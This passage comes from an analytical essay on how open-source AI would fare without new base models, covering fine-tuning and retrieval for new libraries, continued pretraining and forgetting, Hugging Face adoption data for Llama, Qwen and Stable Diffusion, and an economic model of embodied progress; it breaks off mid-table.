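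The model solved some tasks without help because it could write the same thing in ordinary Python.

This kind of lookup, known as retrieval, requires no training and works on the day a library comes out. It did poorly here mainly because the search found only 23% of the functions that the tasks required. More elaborate search methods gained about one more point at most. Even with the right documentation, almost half the tasks remained unsolved. In one failure, at least one input to a multiplication function had to be an ndonnx array, according to the documentation, but DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B passed the function an unconverted input and the program crashed.

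Fine-tuning a model to use a new library requires training examples, and hardly any exist. Zhang and colleagues had the model write its own. It read the documentation of a few functions, invented a task with a solution, and later combined several tasks into harder ones. A program removed solutions that had syntax errors or failed automatic tests, and a model acting as judge removed unrealistic tasks and wrong answers. When DeepSeek-V3 wrote 200 examples straight from the documentation without these steps, 46% contained obvious errors.

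A model may score higher after fine-tuning only because it has learned the expected form of answer, rather than new facts, as *Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge* (2026) warns. With ndonnx, the model did learn the library. Calls to ndonnx functions that don't exist fell from 25.6% of the total to 5.6%, and the model used 53.5% of the functions each task required, up from 22.6%.

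Fine-tuning on the library's raw source code, the closest thing in the experiment to continued pretraining, made the model worse. This fits with *Knowledge-Instruct*, in which Ovadia, Brief and colleagues (2025) argue that continued pretraining on a small body of text is inefficient and makes models forget. They got better results by first rewriting the text as instructions and answers.

Retrieval and fine-tuning can both damage ordinary work, and retrieval did more damage. Zhang and colleagues left retrieval on for a different library, numba-cuda, while Qwen2.5-Coder-7B solved simple, unrelated problems. Its score fell from 85.4% to 59.0%. The fine-tuned Qwen model, with retrieval off, scored 84.0% on the same problems. In a similar test with retrieval on, a Llama model wrote a program that tried to use a graphics chip to check whether some words were in lower case.

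### Learning a function or learning to read the manual

In *NovelAPIBench*, Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested the same Qwen model more broadly, on 1,670 tasks covering 856 new or changed functions from 20 libraries. They kept only tasks that the model had failed three times, which is why it solved just 0.8% without help. It solved 51.0% with retrieval and 71.4% with full information on the right function. With only examples of the function in use, it solved 67.2%, compared with 3.2% when given only a prose explanation of how the function worked.

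They then fine-tuned the model on some functions and tested it on others. The fine-tuned versions still solved at most 2.3% without documentation, but they solved 83% to 85% with it, compared with 71% for the original model. The training taught the model to use documentation, a skill that should stay useful longer than facts about any one library. *ReCode* (Wu, Yao and colleagues, 2025) uses reinforcement learning for the same purpose and reports less harm to general coding than supervised fine-tuning causes.

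In Liu and colleagues' experiment, training on the tested functions helped much less than it did for ndonnx. The model solved 97.4% of its training tasks but only 19.5% of new tasks on the same functions when it had no documentation, so it had mostly memorised the training tasks. The amount of practice probably explains much of the difference. Liu and colleagues gave the model two training tasks per function, while each function came up about 400 times on average in the 20,000 practice problems for ndonnx.

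Practice on that scale is affordable for one library, but someone would have to repeat it for every library programmers use, and again after each major version. Lambert (2026), in *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, suggests deploying one open model with a separate adapter for each skill, which would at least keep the updates separate. The same practice problems can also be used to train more than one model. Zhang and colleagues used problems written by the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to train a model twice its size, and the larger model's score on ndonnx rose from 24.6% to 53.2%.

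### Continued pretraining on recent text

Most of what a model misses after its cutoff is not in any software library's manual. In *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs*, Öncel, Ali and colleagues (2026) tried to update six open models' general knowledge of the world. They trained each model on about 6 billion tokens of educational web pages, which for most of the models were collected between March 2024 and June 2025. That is about 0.14% of the text used to train OLMo 2, one of the model families they tested. A single machine with eight GPUs was enough for the training. They then asked the models questions drawn from daily news.

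The table shows results on true-or-false questions about events after each model's cutoff. "Gained" is the share of all questions that a model got wrong before the update and right after it, and "lost" is the reverse.

| Model | Original training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Gained | Lost | Net change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 4.2 trillion | 600 | 25.3% | 13.1% | +12.2 |
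| Llama 3.1 8B | 15 trillion | 1,900 | 16.0% | 14.2% | +1.9 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 2 trillion | 2,000 | 20.6% | 15.6% | +5.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Up to 9 trillion | 3,000 | 18.1% | 13.2% | +4.9 |
| OLMo 2 1B | 4.2 trillion | 4,200 | 21.5% | 16.7% | +4.8 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Up to 9 trillion | 9,000 | 10.7% | 11.8% | −1.1 |

No model learned without forgetting. Across all their runs, Öncel and colleagues fitted a straight line:

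share lost = 0.60 × share gained + 0.025

By this formula, a model that gains correct answers on 20% of the questions loses them on another 14.5%, for a net gain of 5.5 points. A higher learning rate, which makes each correction to the weights larger, increased both the gains and the losses. An intermediate rate gave the best balance.

General ability barely declined. The average over thirteen standard tests stayed within one percentage point of the starting model, and the largest loss on any one test was six points, in commonsense reasoning. The choice of text helped limit the losses, because between 60% and 70% of the web addresses had appeared in earlier collections, so the models were retrained partly on old material. Training only on unfamiliar text would probably cause more forgetting.

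It isn't clear how many new facts the models learned. On a balanced score from 0 to 1, they improved by an average of 0.043 on events after the cutoff and 0.027 on events before it. They also improved by 0.028 on news published after all of the new training text, so they can't have learned about those events from it. Öncel and colleagues reasonably take this as evidence that the models weren't just repeating memorised pages. But it also suggests that much of the improvement came from something more general, such as better guesses about what the world was like in 2025.

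More text of the same kind didn't help much. When three models were trained on a larger, less carefully filtered set of 40 billion tokens, two scored the same as with the smaller set and the third scored slightly better. In the two models whose progress was tracked, scores levelled off within the first third of training.

Developers without enough memory to train all the weights can use adapters. In Öncel and colleagues' experiments, large adapters absorbed about as much as full training did, but took just as long to train. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* suggests why: post-training data is tiny compared with pretraining data, so storing the changes shouldn't take a trillion weights. For reinforcement learning, even small adapters match full training, according to Thinking Machines Lab's *lora primer*. Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret*, a guide to reproducing the work, puts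 the compute for adapters at about 67% of that for full fine-tuning.

LoRA and full fine-tuning may produce different models even when their scores are equal. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2025) found that the two methods leave weight matrices with very different structures. *LoFT* (Tastan et al.) offers a new kind of adapter that narrows the gap to full fine-tuning, which suggests that ordinary adapters still fall short in some cases. The choice of method hardly matters for one round of updates, but it could matter more after several.

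### What developers can add at a cost

Developers have already made much bigger changes to finished base models. By the usual rule of thumb, they took these shares of the original compute:

| Change to an existing base | Extra tokens | Share of original pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Longer documents, Olmo 3 7B | 50 billion | 0.8% |
| Longer documents, DeepSeek-V3.1 | 840 billion | 5.7% |
| Cheaper reading of long documents, DeepSeek-V3.2 | 944 billion | 6.4% |
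| Image input and much else, Kimi K2.5 | 15 trillion | 97% |

The true shares are somewhat higher for long documents, because the rule leaves out the computation that relates each token to the others, which grows quickly with length.

DeepSeek-V3.2, which reads long inputs selectively, is a good example of how such a conversion works. In the original design, the model compares each token with every earlier one, so a document twice as long takes about four times as much of this work. DeepSeek changed this in four steps:

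1. It added a small component, the indexer, which gives every earlier token a quick and cheap score for relevance.
2. It froze the rest of the model and trained the indexer alone, until its scores resembled the pattern of attention that the model already had.
3. It then let each token attend only to the 2,048 earlier tokens with the highest scores, and trained all the weights together so that the model adjusted to seeing less. Nearly all of the 944 billion tokens went into this step.
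4. It repeated the post-training on the converted model.

For the last token of a 128,000-token document, the model now makes 2,048 full comparisons instead of about 128,000. The indexer still scores every earlier token, but each score takes far less computation than a full comparison. A company with DeepSeek's resources can therefore replace a central part of an old design with about a fifteenth as much training as the first run.

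Adding image input to Kimi K2.5 was far more expensive. Its extra training tokens mixed text and images, and training on them also gave the model newer knowledge and better skills, so image input alone would have cost less. A much cheaper method is to attach a separately trained network that reads images and train mainly the connection between that network and the language model.

Developers can add a language to an existing model by continuing to pretrain it on text in that language. How much training this takes depends on how much of the language the first run covered. The tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, is harder to replace because the model has learned everything in terms of those tokens. If it splits the words of a neglected language into many fragments, every answer in that language takes more computation, even if the model learns the language well.

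Smaller versions also need retraining. Meta made the two smallest Llama 3.2 models by cutting weights out of Llama 3.1 8B and training what remained, with help from the outputs of larger models. Öncel and colleagues report that this training used up to 9 trillion tokens. Training the 1-billion-parameter version on that many tokens would take a little under a tenth of the compute that went into Llama 3.1 8B.

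### What takes a new first run

Continued pretraining can add to a model's data but can't take anything away. If a developer wants new text to make up a share s of everything the model has ever read, the amount needed is

new tokens = original tokens × s / (1 − s)

For new data to make up 10% of a model's total training, a developer must add training equal to 11% of the original run. A quarter requires adding a third of the original run, the point at which European rules begin to treat the modifier as the provider of a new model. Half requires matching the original run. These figures probably overstate the effort, because recent training affects a model more than early training does. Even so, a developer who discovers a much better data mixture can give an old model only limited exposure to it.

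A model's size is even harder to change without training a new base model. A developer can add layers to an old model, much as the makers of Stable Diffusion added input channels, but the new weights are useless until trained, and a larger model takes more compute to train on each token. The leading models have more than a trillion parameters and were trained on tens of trillions of tokens. Thinking Machines Lab considers that scale necessary to represent all the patterns in written human knowledge. Size also affects later training. In reinforcement learning experiments by Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, a larger base model had a higher performance ceiling.

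New base models also allow smaller models to reach a given level of ability. Interconnects' *What comes next with open models* mentions a debate over whether Qwen 3.5 4B is better than the original ChatGPT model. A model of that size takes about 8 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, so it fits on many laptops. Part of this gain comes from post-training and distillation rather than pretraining, and developers could apply both to an older base of the same size. For narrow work, they may not need a newer base. Interconnects notes that recipes already exist for fine-tuning open models on a particular codebase until they match much bigger ones.

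### Heavily trained models may be harder to change

Companies often train small models on far more text than is efficient for training alone, because this makes the models better while keeping them cheap to run. It may also make them a worse starting point for others. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) describes "catastrophic overtraining", in which more pretraining leaves a model less adaptable. According to its theoretical analysis, the damage is worst when the new task is unlike the pretraining, and limiting how far fine-tuning moves the weights may not prevent it. Efforts to get more ability from fewer parameters would make the problem worse. The paper does not settle how much the effect depends on the data and the training method.

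The update experiment gives this idea some support. In the table of news questions, the net gain falls steadily as the number of tokens per parameter rises, except for Llama 3.1 8B, which gained less than its ratio would suggest. But six models are very few, and Öncel and colleagues point out that they also differ in design and data. Heavy pretraining also evidently doesn't always stop a model from learning. Öncel and colleagues gave three Qwen3 models the same treatment without tuning the settings, and all three improved on both old and new events. Alibaba had trained Qwen3 on about 36 trillion tokens, which for the smallest of the three is more than 20,000 per parameter, over twice the figure for Llama 3.2 1B.

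If the effect is real, it would mostly hurt people who work with small models. Kimi K2.5 was trained on about 29 tokens per parameter, or about 950 if only active parameters are counted. Hobbyists can't run a model that large, so they would be left with the base models that are hardest to adapt.

### Flaws that derivatives inherit

A derivative starts with its parent's weights, so it inherits its parent's faults. Some are easy to fix, as Dolphin's new answers about Taiwan showed, but others are hard even to find, because people who build on a model with secret training data can't tell which private details or errors it has memorised. The derivative also inherits its parent's tokenizer, along with any disadvantage it creates for particular languages.

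Today, developers usually fix a base model's faults in the next one, for which they can clean the data and train from scratch. Without a new base model, people would have to patch each fault as they found it, and a patch may only hide the fault. An adapter, for instance, leaves the original weights unchanged, and anyone can remove it. A long freeze would also leave more and more projects depending on the same few base models, so a security weakness in one of them would be present in thousands of derivatives.

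### One, three and five years without a new base

Nobody has watched a field of frozen base models grow old, so these estimates are inference from much shorter experiments.

After one year, most users would notice little. Retrieval would cover recent news and documentation, and volunteers could train adapters for the most popular libraries. Lambert says a leading open model comes out every four to six months, so developers would have missed two or three. Old base models would still be gaining features, since conversions like DeepSeek's take months of work.

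After three years, the models would depend on retrieval for much of their information about the present. Their prompts would be longer, their answers would cost more, and they would return to outdated coding practices whenever the search failed. Yearly updates would take little compute, because three rounds of 6 billion tokens come to about 0.4% of OLMo 2's original training. Forgetting is a bigger worry, because Öncel and colleagues tested only one update, and losses on that scale could add up over several updates unless developers kept mixing in older text.

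After five years, there would be 10 to 15 missed releases, and looking things up would probably work less well than it does now. Each task in *NovelAPIBench* involves only one unfamiliar function, but even with full information about it in the prompt, the model's success rate fell from 86.0% on easy tasks to 44.4% on hard ones, where the function had to fit into a longer program. In a program written five years after the cutoff, many of the parts could be unfamiliar, and the documentation for each would refer to others that the model had never seen. Developers who wanted a model to understand the new material well would probably need trillions of tokens of continued pretraining, as Moonshot used for Kimi K2.5. Very few could pay for that, and the stricter proposals would forbid it.

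## What do open-source developers do when new base models arrive or stop arriving?

The estimates for one, three and five years assume that people would keep working on old base models, though they might lose interest once nothing new appeared. Nobody has cut off the supply of new base models everywhere at once, but individual companies have slowed or stopped their releases, and Hugging Face records show how other developers responded.

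### Three counts of one website

Longpre and colleagues used Hugging Face's internal download logs from June 2020 to August 2025. They counted at most one download per user per day and left out models with fewer than 200 downloads. This left 851,000 of the 1.88 million models, with 2.2 billion downloads in total. Paid annotators recorded details such as size and training method for 2,875 models drawn from each week's 200 most downloaded.

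Laufer and colleagues studied the ancestry of 1.86 million models rather than their use. They built family trees from the parents that uploaders declared. The trees also have dates, but Hugging Face began recording creation dates only in March 2022 and gives every older model that same date.

In *The ATOM Report*, Lambert and Brand (2026) tracked a much smaller group of about 1,500 language models released by the main developers since ChatGPT. They left out image generators and the small classification models that dominate raw download counts. They counted derivatives that named one of the 1,500 as their parent and had more than five downloads. They also used data from OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many hosted models, to see which open models people were actually running.

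| Study | What it counts | Period | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longpre and colleagues | Downloads of all kinds of model | June 2020 to August 2025 | Models more than a year old, in most of the analysis |
| Laufer and colleagues | Declared parents and children | One snapshot from 2025 | Undeclared parents |
| Lambert and Brand | Downloads, derivatives and hosted use of language models | November 2023 to March 2026 | Image models, repackaged copies |

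None of the three can include derivatives that their makers keep private. Cursor's Composer 2, probably the most ambitious derivative described so far, doesn't appear in any of them.

### When a new base model arrives

A base model that opens up a new field can attract many new developers, as Stable Diffusion did in 2022. Longpre and colleagues found that image generators of its type rose from less than 1% of downloads to 20% within about a year. Thousands of people began making adapters for particular artistic styles, and the share of downloads for developers outside the top twenty grew from 20% to more than half.

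Attention to any one release usually fades fast. According to Hugging Face (2026), engagement with an open model tends to peak almost immediately and lasts about six weeks on average. The average hides large differences. Lambert and Brand compare each model's downloads with those of others of similar size at the same age:

relative adoption = downloads t days after release / tenth-highest count in the same size class at t days

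By this measure, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B stood at about 19 a week after its release and about 20 after six months. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 rose from 1.6 after a week to 9.6 after three months, while MiniMax M2.1 fell from 4.2 to 0.8 over the same period. Some new models never catch on, so developers don't simply adopt the latest release.

Derivatives take longer to appear than downloads, because somebody has to make them. Laufer and colleagues plotted the growth of the ten largest family trees and found S-curves: a slow start, a steep rise and then a levelling off. The simplest formula for such a curve is

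N(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

N(t) is the number of models in the family at time t, K is the family's final size, r sets how quickly it grows, and t₀ is the date when it reaches half its final size. If K is 10,000, people add derivatives fastest when the family has 5,000 models. By the time it has 9,000, the rate has dropped to 36% of its peak.

The effect of a freeze depends on what determines K. A family may stop growing because developers run out of worthwhile things to make from its base model, which would happen even if nothing replaced it. Or developers may leave because a better base has come out, and the family would have kept growing without that competition. Both produce the same curve, so the S-curves alone can't support either side.

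The number of models derived from Alibaba's Qwen, the largest family, shows no sign of levelling off. In an August 2026 report quoted by Constellation Research, Hugging Face counted 151,448 Qwen derivatives, 4.7 times as many as Llama's. Developers had added 180 to 210 a day since January, so at least a quarter of the total appeared in those seven months. According to Hugging Face, launches alone can't explain such a steady flow. But Alibaba kept publishing new Qwen models throughout, so the figures are little help in predicting what developers would do if a family stopped getting new models.

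Derivatives are also less varied than their number suggests. Laufer and colleagues compared the descriptions that uploaders attach to their models and found that two fine-tunes of the same parent resemble each other more than they resemble the parent. Developers working separately tend to make the same changes, and one of the most common is narrowing a multilingual model to English. Some of this may only reflect how uploaders fill in the descriptions, since a fine-tune labelled English may still work in Portuguese. Even so, it counts against the hope that uncoordinated derivative work would spread old models to neglected languages.

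### The people who repackage models

Much of the activity around a new release goes into making it easier to run. Three accounts that convert other people's models together received over 22% of the downloads that Longpre and colleagues counted for the year to August 2025. Of these, lmstudio-community supplies language models for a desktop program, comfy supplies models for an image and video program, and mlx-community converts models for Apple computers. Among the models that the study's annotators examined, quantized models rose from 1.1% of downloads in 2023 to 12.2% in 2025.

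This layer has let some users run much larger models than before. The mean size of downloaded models grew from 827 million parameters in 2023 to 20.8 billion in 2025. The median rose only from 326 million to 406 million, so the typical download is still a small model.

Repackaging could continue during a freeze more easily than most kinds of open-source work, because it needs little computing and no new base model. But there would be less of it to do. Popular models already have conversions for every common type of machine, often within days of their release, and making another copy of Llama 3.1 in the same format helps nobody. New chips and better quantization methods would still give people reasons to convert old models again, but doing so would make the models cheaper to run, not more capable.

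Repackagers also account for some of the disagreement between studies. Lambert and Brand exclude copies in the two main formats for home computers from their count of derivatives, because these would far outnumber the fine-tunes. A count that includes them will show much more activity, but much of it is file conversion. In theCUBE Research's *State of Open Models in 2026*, repositories that declare support for the most popular of these formats grew by 464%, while those associated with two widely used libraries for running and fine-tuning models grew by about 16%.

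### Llama after Meta slowed down

Meta's Llama is the best-documented case of a leading model family with fewer new open releases. Meta released Llama 3 in April 2024, the more popular 3.1 models in July, smaller updates later that year and Llama 4 in April 2025. Few open models followed. By the start of 2026, Meta had stopped updating and supporting the family, according to Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models*.

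Whether Llama then declined depends on the measure. These are Lambert and Brand's figures:

| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Share of new derivatives | 44% in August 2024 | 11% in February 2026 |
| Share of use among OpenRouter's top ten open models | 37.4% in January 2025 | Zero by August 2025 |
| Total downloads | 323.7 million by September 2025 | 476.0 million by March 2026 |

Developers appear to have left Llama for models they liked better, rather than because Meta stopped releasing new ones. Llama's share of derivatives peaked in August 2024, one month after the 3.1 models came out, and most of the fall took place over the following nine months, while Meta was still releasing models. Developers could not have exhausted Llama 3.1 in a couple of months. Alibaba released Qwen 2.5 in September 2024, and Lambert and Brand credit it with taking a large part of Llama's share.

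Llama's share of the people publishing fine-tunes stopped falling when Meta's releases became scarce. From May 2025 to March 2026, Llama and Google's Gemma each stayed at about 10%, well ahead of every other family except Qwen. People were still choosing Llama nearly two years after Llama 3, even though newer and stronger models were free to download. Some of them had training data, code and tests built around it, and the old model was probably good enough for many narrow tasks.

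Llama's share of new derivatives fell to a quarter of its peak, but the number of new Llama derivatives may have fallen much less. If developers had meanwhile published four times as many derivatives a month, that number would have stayed the same. Lambert and Brand report the shares without the monthly totals, so it is unclear whether the number fell slightly or severely.

Hosted use collapsed much faster than derivative work, mainly because switching is easy. A customer of OpenRouter can change models by editing one name in a request. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash rose from zero to 27.2% of use among the top open models within about a month of its release in December 2025. The zero for Llama overstates the collapse. OpenRouter supplied figures only for the ten most used open models each month, so a family with many moderately popular models can be missing from the data while plenty of people still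 use it. Longpre and colleagues considered OpenRouter as a source and rejected it, partly because its users favour models that are hard to get elsewhere, whereas almost every cloud company offers Llama.

Meanwhile, downloads continued to rise, by about 25 million a month between September 2025 and March 2026. In May 2026, Llama 3.1 8B was still the most downloaded model of its size, with 152 million downloads since its release. Older models have higher lifetime totals partly because they have been available longer, but that doesn't explain the monthly growth.

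Hugging Face observes that organisations that stagnate soon lose share, and cites DeepSeek's V3, R1 and V3.2 as examples of the frequent updates that keep a developer competitive. All three were built on the same base model, from December 2024. DeepSeek's models accounted for as much as 75.6% of use among OpenRouter's top open models in June 2025 and still had 31.1% in January 2026, when that base was a year old. So a company can keep many users without pretraining a new base if it keeps publishing improved versions of the old one. V3.2 did less well in downloads, though, and never reached the tenth-place mark for its size in the months after its release. DeepSeek could also afford post-training on a scale that few others can match.

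### Why people still download Stable Diffusion 1.5

The image models people use and the ones developers build on have diverged. Stable Diffusion 1.5 came out in October 2022, and a larger successor, Stable Diffusion XL, followed in July 2023. In August 2024 another company, Black Forest Labs, released FLUX.1, and developers moved to it within a year. When Laufer and colleagues took their snapshot of Hugging Face in 2025, one version, FLUX.1-dev, had more direct derivatives than any other model of any kind on the site.

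Many users had not switched to newer base models. In the year to August 2025, two copies of Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator by then almost three years old, together took 3.5% of the downloads that Longpre and colleagues counted for recently created models. DeepSeek-R1, the most downloaded single model in that ranking, took 2.8%. FLUX.1-dev isn't in the top ten, but that may be because it came out right at the start of the period.

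We know about this persistence only because Runway deleted the original. In most of their analysis, Longpre and colleagues count only downloads of models less than a year old. Stable Diffusion 1.5 should therefore have dropped out in late 2023, but the re-uploaded copies counted as new. Other old models may be just as popular without showing up in this analysis. The dataset covers only models that were public when the researchers collected it, so the deletion also left out the downloads from Runway's own page, and nobody can use the dataset to trace the model's popularity from 2022 onwards.

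The deletion also removed a common source of error. Old software often keeps downloading a model long after anyone has a use for it, but software that pointed to Runway's page stopped working. Everyone who downloaded one of the copies used an address that somebody had chosen after August 2024, so these downloads aren't all left over from old software. They don't each represent a new decision either, because correcting the address in one popular program could account for many of them.

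People probably stayed with Stable Diffusion 1.5 partly because of adapters. An adapter made for it won't work on FLUX.1 or even on Stable Diffusion XL, so someone who had collected fifty styles would have had to find or train replacements for all of them. The model is also small enough to run on cheap graphics cards. Both reasons would hold even if the model hadn't improved, and the download figures don't show whether it did.

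People may also keep old models out of inertia. *Ollama in the Wild* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) scanned the internet daily for a year from February 2025 for publicly accessible computers running the program Ollama. The scans show which models people have installed, whereas download counts can include models that nobody set up. The number of different models on offer more than tripled, yet the same common choices kept appearing on both old and new machines. Among machines running versions of Ollama with known security flaws, at most 2.9% were ever upgraded in place. Owners who don't fix a security flaw are unlikely to replace a model that works. However, people who leave a server open to the internet may be more careless than most, and Ollama is only one of several such programs.

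### What download figures count

A Hugging Face download is a request for a file, and much of this traffic is automated. Developers of vLLM, a popular program for running models, use automatic tests that each download OPT-125M, a small model that hardly anyone uses for anything else. An extreme case is all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small model that helps search programs match texts by meaning. theCUBE Research reports that it had about 1.55 billion downloads in the first seven months of 2026. That is about 70% of the total Longpre and colleagues counted for all models over five years, though they limited each user to one download a day.

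The two sources interpret such download counts in nearly opposite ways. TheCUBE Research notes that no model published in 2026 was among the year's 25 most downloaded and concludes that lasting adoption comes from being built into working systems. Longpre and colleagues regard most downloads of old models as noise from outdated software. Both are partly right. A company's search engine that downloads all-MiniLM-L6-v2 each time it restarts is using the model for real work, but counting each download as a separate user would overstate how many users the model has.

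Longpre and colleagues' one-year window removes much of this noise and suits their aim of seeing who was gaining influence over open models, but it is nearly useless for studying a freeze. A year after the last new base model came out, every base model would be too old to count, so the measure would show no direct downloads of them, however widely they were used. The researchers sometimes credit a derivative's downloads to its base model, and that version of the measure would hold up better because new derivatives would still count.

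Small models attract more downloads than large ones because they are cheap to run and convenient for automated tests. Lambert and Brand estimate that a model with 1.5 billion parameters routinely gets 10 to 50 times as many downloads as one with 400 billion. Downloads can also understate use, since a company that downloads DeepSeek-V3 once and serves it to a million customers from its own machines may count as a single download. Spam distorts the count of derivatives. In Lambert and Brand's data, Qwen was ahead of every other family as early as June 2024, two months before Llama's peak, but they attribute most of Qwen's jump that June to junk uploads that slipped past their filter.

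Published download totals for the same model family can be hard to reconcile. Praas, Balland and Ríos (2025) report more than 500 million downloads of Llama 3.1 and 3.2 in 2025 alone, even though they stopped counting a year after each model's release. Lambert and Brand count 476 million for all Llama models from November 2023 to March 2026. The larger number may include converted copies and derivatives, and the smaller one leaves out unexplained spikes before July 2025. For Qwen, Fortune (2026) reports more than 3 billion downloads in six months, but CCPIT's *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026) gives 3 billion as the cumulative total across all platforms, including China's ModelScope, and 2.045 billion for Hugging Face in 2026.

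These problems matter less for comparisons within one dataset than for absolute numbers. Qwen overtook Llama by every measure Lambert and Brand tried, and no plausible amount of spam would reverse Qwen's rise from 1% to 69% of new derivatives. Differences of a few points and claims about how many people use a model are much less reliable.

### Why none of these cases was a freeze

Mistral was the base for 57% of new derivatives in December 2023, but the lead later passed to Llama and then to Qwen as developers moved to bases they considered better. These moves show a strong preference for newer bases, but they don't show that the old ones could no longer be improved. Under a worldwide ban, the developers who left Llama 3.1 for Qwen 2.5 would have had no newer base to move to and would have had to either keep building on Llama 3.1 or stop.

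Some developers who moved to newer base models would probably have stayed with the old ones and worked harder on them if nothing newer had arrived. If a leading open model comes out every four to six months, as Lambert estimates, a team that spends three months on a difficult fine-tune may have only a month or two before a newer base outdoes it. Waiting often makes more sense. If developers knew no new base was coming, the same work could stay useful for years, and projects that look wasteful today, such as large collections of practice tasks for one model, would become worthwhile. Current behaviour may therefore understate what people would do with old weights.

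In other ways, a freeze could do more harm than Meta's slowdown did. People who still fine-tune Llama can use Qwen or DeepSeek models to write training examples, and they borrow methods that laboratories developed for newer bases. In a freeze, those sources would also stop improving. New releases also attract newcomers and investment, as Stable Diffusion did, and without new releases, volunteers might leave for other hobbies. Meta's slowdown did not test these effects, because it affected only one model family while the rest of the field was growing quickly.

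Scientists' use of language models gives a rough idea of what happens when replacements come more slowly. Trišović (2026), in *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science*, tracked 62 models across more than 108,000 papers, separating papers that used a model from those that only mentioned it. Use of a typical model rises, peaks and declines. Models from 2019 peaked after about four years, and those from 2022 after two. With each later release year, the time to peak was 27% shorter and the lifespan, defined as the time that use stays above half its maximum, was 23% shorter. Release year predicted both better than a model's size or whether its weights were open.

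A natural explanation is that researchers kept models longer when there were fewer to replace them. Trišović considers the data consistent with this, though the data don't show the cause. The result could also be biased because the data end in 2025. A model from 2022 can't yet have shown a peak after four years, and models whose use was still rising are left out. Trišović reports that the result holds when she changes the minimum age of the models included, which reduces this concern but doesn't remove it. If the lack of replacements is the cause, researchers would use existing models for considerably longer under a freeze, whatever happened to the models' quality.

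Supporters of the freeze argument can fairly say that new bases attract most of the activity and that developers quickly leave an old base when a better one is free. Their opponents can point to the tenth of derivative makers who stayed with Llama, the lasting demand for Stable Diffusion 1.5, and DeepSeek's year on a single base. Neither side can draw conclusions about capability from this evidence, because none of the three studies measured whether derivatives made in the second year were better than those made in the first.

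### What a better test would look like

Researchers could get some of the missing evidence from existing records by taking a few dozen base models and counting new derivatives in the weeks before and after a clearly better replacement appeared. If the count held steady until the replacement came and then dropped, competition from the new model was what limited work on the old one. If the count had already been falling for months, developers were running out of things to do with the old model. The most useful cases would be model families whose replacements came late and fields where no replacement has come, such as base models for less common languages or for specialised scientific data.

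The quality of derivatives is harder to measure than their number. Researchers would have to find the best derivative of each base model at the end of every quarter and run them all on the same unpublished tests, with equal memory and equal computation per answer. Rising scores would mean that developers were still getting more out of the old weights, and the size of each quarter's rise would show how quickly the gains were shrinking. PostTrainBench comes close to this, since its base models stayed the same while the agents that trained them improved. But except on a few narrow tests, the agents' versions still scored below those post-trained by the models' makers.

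The test would also need to separate gains that were possible when the base model came out from gains that depend on later resources. Much of the improvement in a 2026 fine-tune of Llama 3.1 may come from examples generated by another 2026 model, one that a freeze would have prevented. Researchers could run the fine-tuning twice, first with only the teacher models, data and tools that existed when the base model came out, and then with everything released since. The difference between the two scores would estimate how much of today's progress in derivative models depends on others continuing to train new models. Few uploaders document their work well enough for this, so fully open projects like Olmo would be the easiest place to start.

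## How much is one more base model worth?

Developers tend to move to a newer base model when a better one is free, but the move doesn't reveal how much they gain. Some may get a far more capable model, while others only save themselves a week of fine-tuning. The marginal value of a base model is the difference it makes to what people can do:

marginal value = best result with the new base − best result without it

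Both results are for the same date and budget, and both include later training. People often compare a new model with an old one as it was first released, which credits the new base with everything developers have since learned about post-training. The comparison also goes wrong when developers have used the new model as a teacher for older ones. Some of the older models' performance then comes from the new model, so the second term should describe how they would perform if the new base had never existed.

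The value of one more base model depends on what else is available. If two companies publish equally good models in the same month, either would be worth a lot on its own, but the second adds almost nothing to the first. The work of switching, such as replacing a collection of adapters, also reduces the new model's value.

### New machines and better methods

Economists met a similar problem when they tried to explain growth. In 1957 Robert Solow published a model in which technical progress raises the output of all equipment, old and new alike. Three years later he criticised this assumption. It treats all progress as a kind of time-and-motion study, which reorganises the work and leaves the machines as they are, although many inventions have no effect until someone builds them into new equipment. Greenwood and Jovanovic (2001), in *Accounting for Growth*, set out both versions:

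neutral progress: y = z × F(k, l)

embodied progress: y = F(k, l), where dk/dt = q × i − δ × k

Here y is output, k is capital, l is labour, and δ is the rate at which machines wear out. With neutral progress, a rise in z makes every existing machine more productive. With embodied progress, a rise in q, the quality of newly built machines, affects output only through i, the investment in new machines. If investment stops, embodied progress stops too, even if designs keep improving.

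The argument that restricting new foundation models would freeze open-source AI assumes that most progress is built into the base models. The argument that progress would continue assumes that much of it doesn't depend on which base model is used, because a better post-training method can work on a 2024 base model as well as on a 2026 one.

Unlike machines, model weights don't wear out and cost almost nothing to copy, so one laboratory's investment can give every open-source developer a new base model at once. Adopting it still costs money, because each team has to repeat its own fine-tuning and testing. Greenwood and Jovanovic cite an estimate that implementing new technologies in the United States costs about twenty times as much as the research behind them, since the research is paid for only once while every user has to pay for adoption.

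Greenwood and Jovanovic also describe an old dispute over whether the distinction matters. Denison argued in 1964 that it mattered little for policy, because a one-year change in the average age of equipment would hardly affect output. They answer that different kinds of progress call for different policies. Denison's calculation gives some reason to think a one-year pause in training would do little harm, but it doesn't apply to a permanent ban, under which the average age of base models would rise every year.

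### Three years with and without new bases

A simple model shows what each side has to assume. Suppose capability stands at 100 on some scale when the last base comes out, and that with a new base every year it would rise by 10 points annually. Of those 10 points, e come with the new base and n come from later improvements such as better post-training. Without new bases, developers still gain n points in the first year, but each following year brings only a fraction d of the previous year's gain, because the old base has less room left. After T years, capability is:

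with new bases: 100 + (e + n) × T

without new bases: 100 + n × (1 + d + d² + … + dᵀ⁻¹)

The rates below are illustrations, not estimates. With new bases, every row would reach 130 after three years.

| e (embodied) | n (later work) | d | Year 1 without new bases | Year 2 | Year 3 | Shortfall in year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 1 | 108 | 116 | 124 | 6 |
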